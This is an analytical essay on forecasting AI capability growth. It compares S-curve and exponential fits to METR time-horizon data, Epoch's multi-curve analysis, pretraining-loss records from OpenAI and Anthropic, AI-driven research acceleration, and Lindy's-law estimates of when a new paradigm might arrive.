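Claude Opus 4.6 was much harder to reconcile with that ceiling. METR added it on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. In early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave its horizon as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Even the lower end is well above three and a half hours. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite estimated to take humans more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time. By November, as Faisal reported, the best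 models had horizons of about a work week, nearly 12 times the ceiling.

The model with separate base and reasoning curves allowed more growth, but apparently not enough. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, when a seven-month doubling time from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's level would have given a time horizon of about five and a half hours. By then the reasoning curve had passed its inflection point, so it could add at most about one more doubling, and the base curve could add only a little. The model's ceiling was therefore very roughly 10 to 15 hours. Opus 4.6 was in that range five months before the projection was due to level off, and later models have far exceeded it.

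A forecaster who rejected the S-curve and used METR's long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, would also have forecast too low, though by less. Extending that trend for a year from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives about nine hours for November 2026, less than a quarter of the actual figure. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the new tasks alone are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

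People who expected fast exponential growth also had trouble interpreting single readings. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In March, after seeing the estimate for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The work-week figure from November is at the top of her January range and far below her March guess.

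*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* awards the Wharton curve first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", because the next model released landed far above it. That is slightly unfair to the curve's authors, who said they were not making a rigorous forecast, considered continued exponential growth plausible, and aimed "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". But their abstract also makes a claim that has held up poorly, that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods.

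The later version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still puts the inflection point in the past and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. What happened to the curve supports that recommendation.

### Why early measurements hardly constrain a ceiling

A small example shows how sensitive the ceiling is. Suppose METR measures the best model at three equally spaced dates and gets 1 hour, 2 hours and then a third figure, C. Exactly one logistic curve passes through three such points, and its ceiling in hours works out as

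K = 1 / (1 − C/4)

| Third measurement | Shortfall from 4 hours | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 hours | 20% | 5 hours |
| 3.6 hours | 10% | 10 hours |
| 3.8 hours | 5% | 20 hours |
| 3.9 hours | 2.5% | 40 hours |
| 4 hours or more | None | No ceiling |

METR's estimates usually have an error of up to a factor of two in either direction, so the results for the same three models could fit either progress that has practically stopped or progress that will never stop.

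The estimate improves once growth has visibly slowed. If the three measurements are 5, 10 and 15 hours, the estimated ceiling is 20 hours, and the second measurement falls exactly on the inflection point. Changing the third measurement by 5% moves the estimate only to about 17 or 24 hours. By then, though, the best model has reached three quarters of the ceiling, so the forecast has lost most of its value.

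Results from more AI models help, but less than one might hope. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from early 2026, fitted four curves to METR's results, each relating a model's ability to its release date. One was a plain exponential in the horizon, two could accelerate, and one levelled off at a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, including on an estimate of how well they would predict unseen results. The first three reached a month-long horizon within ten months of one another, but the curve with a ceiling almost never reached it.

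Thomas Kwa of METR replied that its data go back to 2019 and that most of the alternative shapes would probably fit the early years badly. The author then repeated the analysis with all the data and found the four shapes even closer together. So Ge and colleagues had good grounds for saying that the record could not rule out a plateau, though it also could not rule out acceleration, which is closer to what happened.

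Measurements can also get worse when forecasters need them most. Of METR's 228 tasks, only five take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR therefore gave no precise figure above 16 hours when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. A real slowdown at 20 hours would have been almost impossible to detect with those tasks. METR has since added much longer ones, but few people have time for tasks that take weeks, so human timings will probably remain scarce.

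### Solar power and birth rates

The same essay on Astral Codex Ten ranks forecasts of solar power and birth rates second and third in its hall of fame. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, compared successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* with the solar capacity countries later installed. The editions repeatedly forecast that installations would level off almost immediately, but installations kept growing at about the same rate. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that declines in countries' birth rates would soon slow, but the declines have usually continued.

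A birth rate cannot fall below zero, and the world will not install solar panels forever, but knowing this did not help the forecasters predict when either trend would stop. They seem to have assumed that a trend that had already gone surprisingly far must be near its end, but how far it had gone was poor evidence for that.

These cases are in the essay because the forecasts failed, so they do not show how often such forecasts fail in general. Some trends do level off, as processor clock speeds did. Counting failures can also mislead. If a trend lasts 20 years and then stops, someone who predicts the end every year will be wrong 19 times, while someone who always predicts another year of growth will be right 19 times but miss the only change. The birth-rate projections may be a current example, since the essay says that South Korea's decline may have ended, while those of Colombia and Chile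 continue.

### When knowledge of the mechanism reveals a ceiling

Epidemiologists can often estimate a ceiling early, because they don't have to get it from the curve. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the number of infected people I grows as

dI/dt = r · I · (1 − I/N)

Each infected person passes the disease on at rate r, but a share I/N of the people they meet already have it. Infections therefore follow a logistic curve whose ceiling is N, the size of the population. In the first weeks, a city of one million and a city of ten million would report nearly identical case numbers, so a forecaster would have to get the ceiling from a census.

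Recovery and immunity lower the ceiling in a way that epidemiologists can also calculate. If each case infects R₀ others at the start, the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

With an R₀ of 2, this gives about 80%. The estimate can be wrong, for example if people stay at home once they hear about the disease, but it is far better than any estimate from fitting a curve to the first hundred cases.

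Engineers can also use thermodynamics to calculate an engine's maximum efficiency from the temperatures between which it works, whether existing engines are close to that limit or far below it. For the airspeed record, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that a good engineer could have worked out the limit of ramjets and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay for a successor.

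Forecasters understand some of the inputs to AI progress this well. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning cannot keep taking a larger share of computing power. At the time, the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. METR's figure for the doubling time was still 3.6 months in November 2026, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, though the prediction has another year to run. Even if it comes true, it gives no level at which progress would stop.

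Predicting a ceiling on capability would require a theory of how much ability a given method can produce from given inputs, and nobody has one that works for language models. Researchers don't know why scaling laws hold, so they can't say where they would fail. The essay therefore argues that people who predict a plateau should present their model of the inputs, such as the growth of data centres and progress in algorithms, and explain where other forecasters' models go wrong.

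The Wharton model with separate factors only partly meets this demand. It specifies two mechanisms, but it estimates both ceilings from the same horizons it is meant to explain. This is like inferring a city's population from the early case numbers in an epidemic. Separate measurements would make the approach much stronger. Researchers could track base models by their pretraining loss, and compare models from the same base with and without reasoning training to see how the gain from that training changes over time.

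The best candidate for a ceiling that could be predicted from how models are trained is work that computers cannot grade, because it gives reinforcement learning less to learn from. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results fit a ceiling, but they come from a single date and fit a curve that started later equally well. Only repeated tests can distinguish the two.

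Reasoning about the mechanism can also suggest that there is no ceiling, at least on METR's scale. Cotra observes that very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. Most large software projects consist of smaller pieces that different people can work on in parallel. If AI agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers and divide up a project while others do the parts, and together they could make progress on projects of any size. The measured horizon would then rise steeply instead of levelling off.

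Cotra doubts that this will fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months, and the agents could not yet do a task that long. But AI agents cost less than people and are more patient about keeping records, so she thinks the method could go surprisingly far.

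## Whether the AI record is one line or several

Ge, Bastani and Bastani used a separate curve for reasoning models and tried to estimate where it would level off. It is easier to check whether the record so far looks like one line or several, which Epoch AI attempted in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026).

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch's researchers used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two others that they built in much the same way as the ECI. One of these two combines several maths benchmarks, including FrontierMath, whose hardest problems are at research level. The other uses WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

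Steady progress is a straight line on each of these scales. The researchers fitted eight curves, where y is the score and t is the number of years since the first result.

| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| One line | y = a + bt | Steady progress throughout |
| Reasoning split | Two independent lines | A different level and slope for reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at the best-fitting date | One change of slope, whatever its cause |
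| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Mild acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A slope that rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A slope that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | A slope that rises exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth that reaches infinity at date t₀ |

The time horizon is expressed as a logarithm, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means it grows double exponentially, the kind of growth Kurzweil described.

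Curves with more parameters can usually match past data more closely, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. For the time horizon, they first fitted the curves to models released up to January 2024 and compared the predictions with later data. They then added the next model, repeated the process, and continued to the end of the record. This method is expanding-window cross-validation, a form of hindcasting. The main score was the typical error over the following six months, a period they had chosen in advance.

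The researchers repeated the exercise with four versions of the data. One kept only models that set a record, and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, partly so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The researchers also checked whether removing a single model, or a tenth of the days, would change which curve ranked first. Their main conclusions held in all four versions.

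On three of the four measures, curves that allow for a speed-up did clearly better than a single line. The reasoning split did best across those three. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single line did best.

WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. If that is why progress on WeirdML stayed steady, the exception supports the paradigm view, since a new training method should help most where developers apply it. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so Epoch could easily have missed a break.

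### What Epoch could not separate

Within a few months, the companies building reasoning models began to use much more reinforcement learning, train models to write out their reasoning, and use more computing power on each answer. Epoch's data can't show how much each change contributed to the faster slope. A forecaster needs to know this to estimate how long that slope will last, because a company that can no longer afford longer answers might still be able to do much more reinforcement learning.

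On each measure, several of the other accelerating curves did about as well as the reasoning split. The record therefore fits either a sudden change of method or a gradual acceleration. Both match the past few years, but their forecasts for the next few differ enormously. The two-line fit extends the present slope of reasoning models indefinitely, whereas the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

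None of the eight curves has a ceiling. Epoch's result is evidence that reasoning models are on a separate line, but it doesn't show whether that line is the early part of an S-curve. Someone who favours paradigm curves because they expect each method to level off needs other evidence for that expectation.

The researchers also had the advantage of hindsight. The procedure fits each curve without later results, but the researchers chose the candidate curves in 2026. The first window for the time horizon ends in January 2024, when there were no reasoning models, so nobody could have fitted the second line then. The reasoning split describes what happened well, but a forecaster in early 2024 could have used it only by guessing that a new training method was coming and how much it would help.

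METR's own estimates show the same break. It earlier estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months over the whole record, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. For models released from 2024 on, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. On a logarithmic chart, the later slope is twice as steep. In its original 2025 paper, METR suspected that the trend had changed, but it had only six recent models as evidence.

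Errors in the human timings probably did not create the break, since ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time hardly changed when he allowed for them. He could not test whether METR hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks. If it did, they would have finished sooner, making long tasks look shorter than they should, and METR would be underestimating recent growth.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

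An aggregate can rise steadily while its components stall and restart. Outsiders could rarely check whether this had happened at the leading companies, which seldom publish their pretraining losses. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He regards pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and most other methods as ways of harnessing it.

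OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The differences look small because they are averaged over every token. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, compared with 40% at 0.91 and 47% at 0.76.

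Most of the fall in loss after GPT-4 came very late. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

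Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Because there are so few models, the ratio depends on the method. METR's estimates range from four to ten times, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports.

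Part of the flat stretch could come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more of the text and is harder to predict, so a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. If later models still scored 0.91, they would have improved without the chart showing it. But the change happened once, in 2024, so it can't explain the drop in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the whole chart is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI says the test sample is small.

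### Why loss broke its trend and the ECI did not

A sudden improvement in base models should presumably show up in what finished models can do. Yet METR sees no break in early 2026 in the ECI or in its own capability index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update. On 5 December METR published a possible explanation in a note it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports.

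According to Techkoll, METR's researchers think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a problem. One model might still make progress after ten pages of working, while another stops making progress after two. Skill at using these tokens can raise benchmark results even if the base model hardly changes. The ECI and MCI both reflect this skill because models can write as much as they need. Pretraining loss does not reflect it, and overfeed.news quotes OpenAI as saying that a model's written reasoning does not lower its loss.

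METR's hypothesis easily explains why capability rose from 2023 to 2025 while the loss stayed flat, but it explains 2026 less well. If two components add up to a straight line and one suddenly speeds up, the other has to slow down at about the same time. Perhaps OpenAI's models stopped getting better at using long answers just as their pretraining improved, but the hypothesis needs evidence of that. Alternatively, the ECI may tend to turn any steady run of releases into a straight line because of how researchers choose its benchmarks.

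On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but emphasised that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which had brought Anthropic large gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies measured loss on different data, so the charts don't show whose base models are better.

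The contrast matters for a rival explanation of OpenAI's drop. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that delayed work arrived all at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then apply two years of ordinary human discoveries to a model it already had plenty of spare computing power for. gw doesn't insist that this is right, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

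A backlog at one company would explain why Anthropic, which had no such gap in its progress, shows a weaker break. It would also change how a forecaster should extrapolate. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. The table shows how long OpenAI would take to get from 0.76 to 0.70. The middle row uses the average rate since GPT-4's release in March 2023, which includes both the delay and the catching up.

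| Which past the forecaster uses | Fall in loss per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years |
| GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 | About 0.04 | About 1.5 years |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | Under 5 months |

If gw is right, the middle row is probably the best guide, because a company can clear a backlog only once. If AI systems themselves are now finding improvements in pretraining, progress might even be faster than the last row implies.

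### What each view can claim from the loss record

Defenders of one overall curve have a good example in OpenAI's pretraining, which twice gave worse guidance than the aggregate. A forecaster who followed only OpenAI's pretraining would have seen a long stall and expected AI progress to slow, while the ECI and the time horizon were speeding up. In 2026 the same forecaster would have expected a sudden acceleration in capability, but the ECI shows none.

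Defenders of separate curves can reply that this depended on a second method arriving in time. If reinforcement learning for reasoning had come two years later, forecasters using a line through the earlier data would have had no warning. Defenders can also point out that the aggregate changed slope in 2024, when the new method arrived. Someone who knew how little OpenAI had invested in the method, and how well it was working, had reason to expect the change.

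However, the loss record counts against the simplest form of the paradigm view, in which each method follows one S-curve and then stops improving. An S-curve fitted in late 2025 to OpenAI's losses would have had a ceiling close to GPT-4's level, but the loss started falling again soon afterwards. Pretraining behaved more like the technologies in Sood and Tellis's study, which tended to improve in steps.

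OpenAI's own figures give a reason not to read the flat stretch as a ceiling. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came more than a year later. Pretraining could therefore still lower the loss in 2025 if the company was willing to train and run a bigger model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like the same chart drawn with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Several years without a larger training run would then appear as a cluster of points, while a real limit would appear as a curve that flattens even as compute grows.

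Forecasters could also divide pretraining further. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of public data sets and published training recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025. They could not compare losses because the training data differed, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made pretraining 12 times as compute-efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as compute-efficient. If the same holds for large models, which is uncertain, most of the apparent progress in the method is progress in collecting and filtering text. A forecaster who separates paradigms because their inputs differ would then have a reason to give data its own curve.

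### OpenAI's line and Anthropic's line

The record of the best AI at each date also combines different companies. From August to October 2026, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the team's findings. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and the team said the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

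The remaining evidence relies mostly on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

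When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The team suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that other companies tune their models more to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, while accepting that other factors probably mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If AI is the main cause, forecasters have a reason to favour an accelerating aggregate curve. AI that helps researchers should speed up work on every training method, including methods not yet invented, and a curve fitted to one paradigm would miss most of that speedup.

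Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help researchers would need for progress to double. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each had supplied half of the old growth and only algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Discovering better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, so Cotra used a simple model in which the two matter equally:

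progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

Tripling this progress with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times as much at the start, and perhaps ten times by now, because researchers who progress faster use up the easier discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The match gives some support to METR's explanation, although people's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence.

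In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist replied to METR with a simpler explanation. The slope of the best ECI score at each date roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 because of a change at OpenAI, which then set most of the records for a while. The slope for Anthropic's models did not increase in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI. Each company has therefore sped up once. nostalgebraist suggests that both speed-ups may have the same cause, the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which would have reached Anthropic a year later.

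Invented figures show how the two accounts differ. Suppose OpenAI gained 7 points a year before its break and 14 afterwards, and Anthropic gained 8 and then 16. The industry's best score would rise by 7 or 8 points a year at first, by 14 while OpenAI led, and by 16 once Anthropic took the lead. The second break would hardly show in the industry's record, even though Anthropic's pace had doubled. If AI assistance had instead doubled the speed of companies already benefiting from reinforcement learning, the best score would now be rising four times as fast as in early 2024, and it isn't.

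The ECI shows no break in early 2026, which also favours nostalgebraist's account, since OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily too. METR's lower figure when it counts every developer favours it as well. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before its trend changed. nostalgebraist's account therefore depends on when Anthropic scaled the method up, which outsiders can't check.

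METR and nostalgebraist may disagree more about why the speed-up has lasted than about what started it. Cotra thinks a mixture of causes started it and AI now sustains it. A late gain from reinforcement learning could have come first, with AI assistance replacing it as it faded. METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI were removed from the published version. One of the Anthropic researchers METR quotes favoured a different cause, which appears there only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

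dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the points also fit a jump followed by a smaller change of slope. The jump comes with Mythos, a family of Anthropic models larger than the Opus models before it, and the slope afterwards is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump without any change of slope, but this combination is harder to exclude. Part of the apparent acceleration would then be a one-off gain from a bigger model. Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes also mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor.

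Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that progress was faster even if AI was not the main cause. If AI did not add much research labour, each unit of research must have produced more progress than before, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also sped up. A forecaster who rejects METR's explanation still has to decide whether whatever else caused the speed-up will last. Reinforcement learning that arrived late could stop contributing at the same point for Anthropic as for OpenAI, while AI assistance should continue to grow as models improve.

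The best score across the industry is usually enough to forecast when AI will be able to do a month-long software job, because it doesn't matter which company's model does it. But that score can mislead when used to explain why the pace of progress changed. OpenAI led during the months when the slope changed, so Epoch's split between reasoning models and others may partly be a split between OpenAI and its competitors.

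### The choice of vertical axis

All these comparisons of slopes depend on the scale. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have abilities of 1, 2 and 3, so progress is steady. If we replace each ability C with 2^C, the abilities become 2, 4 and 8, and progress is exponential. If we also change the formula for expected test scores so that it first takes the base-2 logarithm of the new number, it predicts the same results on every test. No test result can therefore show which scale is right. Lewis's objection, that no measure of AI capability has equal units, applies to claims that progress is accelerating just as it does to claims that progress is exponential.

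Finding the same break on several measures helps only a little, because the three on which Epoch found a speed-up all focus on programming and maths and could share a distortion. dprkay adds that the ECI may be biased towards straight lines. Researchers design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and companies train models in response to the benchmarks, so the scale and what it measures develop together.

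Claims about which AI model is better are much safer than claims about how much better it is. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the quality of AI models from their benchmark results and used those estimates to calculate how fast the price of a given level of quality was falling. The price fell by 0.73 a year in natural logarithms, or roughly half. Removing the benchmarks that models might have seen in training barely changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new versions, but it changed the estimated yearly price decline by 0.49 on the same logarithmic scale.

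Some of the evidence about paradigms depends only on how the models rank, so it holds whatever the right scale is. Equal losses stay equal on any scale. If the tokenizer did not distort the figures, then OpenAI's pretraining made almost no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-4o and o3 had clearly different capabilities despite nearly equal losses. This shows that progress can come from one method while another stalls.

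Comparisons of speed can also hold when the scale is relabelled, if the speeds cover the same range of scores. If one company took a year to get from 130 to 140 and another took six months, the second was faster on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Forecasters could compare OpenAI and Anthropic in this way. Epoch's finding that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models depends more on the choice of scale, because most of their progress was at scores that other models never reached.

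METR's time horizon has an advantage here because hours of human work mean something outside the test. Its scale may still be uneven, and the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could explain a burst of progress. If it did, growth should have slowed once models passed 30 minutes, but it did not. The horizon doubled about every five and a half months between GPT-4 (4 minutes, March 2023) and o3 (92 minutes, April 2025), then about every four months until it reached a work week in November 2026. METR changed its tasks along the way, so the second figure is rough, but the easy stretch cannot have produced the whole speed-up.

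A forecaster who wants the date of a particular event needs a scale on which a simple curve predicts well, but the units need not be equal. The logarithm of the time horizon has been such a scale for seven years, apart from the change of slope in 2024. Completing a month-long job would be the same event on another scale, but a trend that is straight on the logarithmic scale would be curved on the other, so extending a straight line on that scale would give a different date.

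## How long the wait for a new paradigm would be

Extending a trend in the time horizon makes sense only while some method keeps the horizon rising. If language models levelled off, further progress would depend on how soon researchers found something to replace them. Forecasters disagree about whether language models will need to be replaced, and about how to estimate the wait if they do.

### Whether current methods are enough

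Sarma and colleagues call this "arguably the central disagreement" in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that developers will have reached it, or at least fully automated AI research, basically by scaling language models. He counted reinforcement learning on top of a language model as part of that route. He had not thought the figure through carefully, but found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%. For superintelligence, he guessed about 30%.

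Greenblatt's 65% applies only if AGI comes before 2035. That condition favours language models, because a route that companies are already following is more likely to reach AGI by then than one that nobody has found. The probability he would give to language models ever being enough could well be lower.

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, have put the chance that the first AGI will be a transformer at 44%. The market, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, counts as a transformer any network that mainly uses attention layers to relate one part of the input to another. That definition would include a transformer that kept learning while in use, which many sceptics would call a new paradigm, but exclude a chatbot trained in the usual way on a different kind of network.

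Surveys of researchers have the same problem with definitions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 researchers whether adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI, and 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely", TechSpot reports. Fortune (2025) took this as support for Yann LeCun, but many of them may expect only modest changes to be necessary. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes "evolutions" of the current paradigm, which large research communities are already working on, from paradigm shifts, such as completely new network designs or ways of training. It says human-level AI will require some evolutions, so someone who agreed with it could reject pure scaling without expecting a new paradigm. The survey also came out in March 2025, before AI's mathematical proofs, and two thirds of the participants were academics, according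 to The Decoder.

The answer also depends on the goal. Someone could think language models are unlikely to reach AGI but have a good chance of completing a month-long software job, which is only about two doublings away.

Experts have not been good at naming the next method in advance. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, researchers chose from a list the approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI, and could pick several. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), 39.6% picked artificial neural networks, fewer than picked cognitive science, and 32.5% picked methods that were "currently completely unknown". *From AGI to ASI* describes true paradigm shifts as nearly impossible to predict. A forecaster who accepts that can still try to use the frequency of past shifts to estimate when the next one will come.

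### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, makes such an estimate with Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifespan will, at the median, last as long again as it has lasted. Suppose something will last T years in total, and an observer comes across it at a random moment, when it is a years old. The share of its life that has passed, a/T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It will end within the next t years if T is less than a + t, or in other words if the share that has passed is more than a/(a + t). The chance of that is

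1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

When t equals a, this is one half.

Alexander's example is a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. If that was 10 minutes ago, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is 60/70, or 86%. If it was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in a billion.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies the rule to the trend in AI capability, which it dates from 2019. The chance that a seven-year trend ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. In his essay on new paradigms, Alexander uses the same rule to estimate the wait for a successor. The chance that one arrives reaches 25% after a further third of the current paradigm's age. The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. For deep learning, which is 16 years old, the equivalent period is a little over five years. He concludes that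 people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still give that paradigm a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, about as soon as many believers in language models expect AGI itself.

The 22% depends on when the trend began. Alexander says we should measure the trend's age from when it last changed shape. METR and Epoch AI both found that progress sped up in 2024, which makes the current trend about two years old and raises the chance of another change within two years to 50%. The rule can't be used to predict whether that change would be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

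The forecast also depends on whether "as long again" refers to the median or the mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien civilisations might last, derives the law from the mean. If the mean remaining life equals the current age a, the chance of surviving another t years is (a/(a + t))² instead of a/(a + t). The chance that the seven-year trend ends within two years then rises from 22% to 40%. In the median version, which Alexander uses, the mean remaining life is infinite because a few extremely long waits dominate the average.

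### How big the next paradigm has to be

Alexander's own list of landmarks gives very different waits depending on which landmark the next advance has to match. The table applies the formula to the four years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030.

| Last advance of the required size | Years since | Chance of another by the end of 2030 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2 | 67% | 2028 |
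| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 4 | 50% | 2030 |
| Transformer | 9 | 31% | 2035 |
| Deep learning | 16 | 20% | 2042 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 59 | 6% | 2085 |

The reference class problem also arises within the paradigm view. Two forecasters can agree that language models will level off and use the same formula, but still differ by a factor of ten on the chance of a successor by 2030 if they choose different reference classes.

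Sceptics can narrow this down by saying what they think is missing. In 2022, Marcus answered the title question of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* with "Probably so". He still thinks current AI is far from general intelligence, even with reasoning models, so he presumably has a bigger change in mind. Steven Byrnes expects a much bigger change than the one that brought in transformers, which suggests at least the deep-learning row. For that row, the formula gives a 50% chance that the wait is between 5 and 48 years. Byrnes's own guess of 5 to 25 years has the same lower end but leaves out the longest waits.

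The 31% is the chance of any advance as important as the transformer by 2030, but such an advance may not supply what language models lack. If only half of such advances would, the chance that the first one arrives by 2030 and supplies it is about 15%. Alexander's calculation treats the next big advance as the one sceptics are waiting for.

### When age is a good guide

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves objected to the derivation itself, examining a version that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had published in 1993. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and gave it a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

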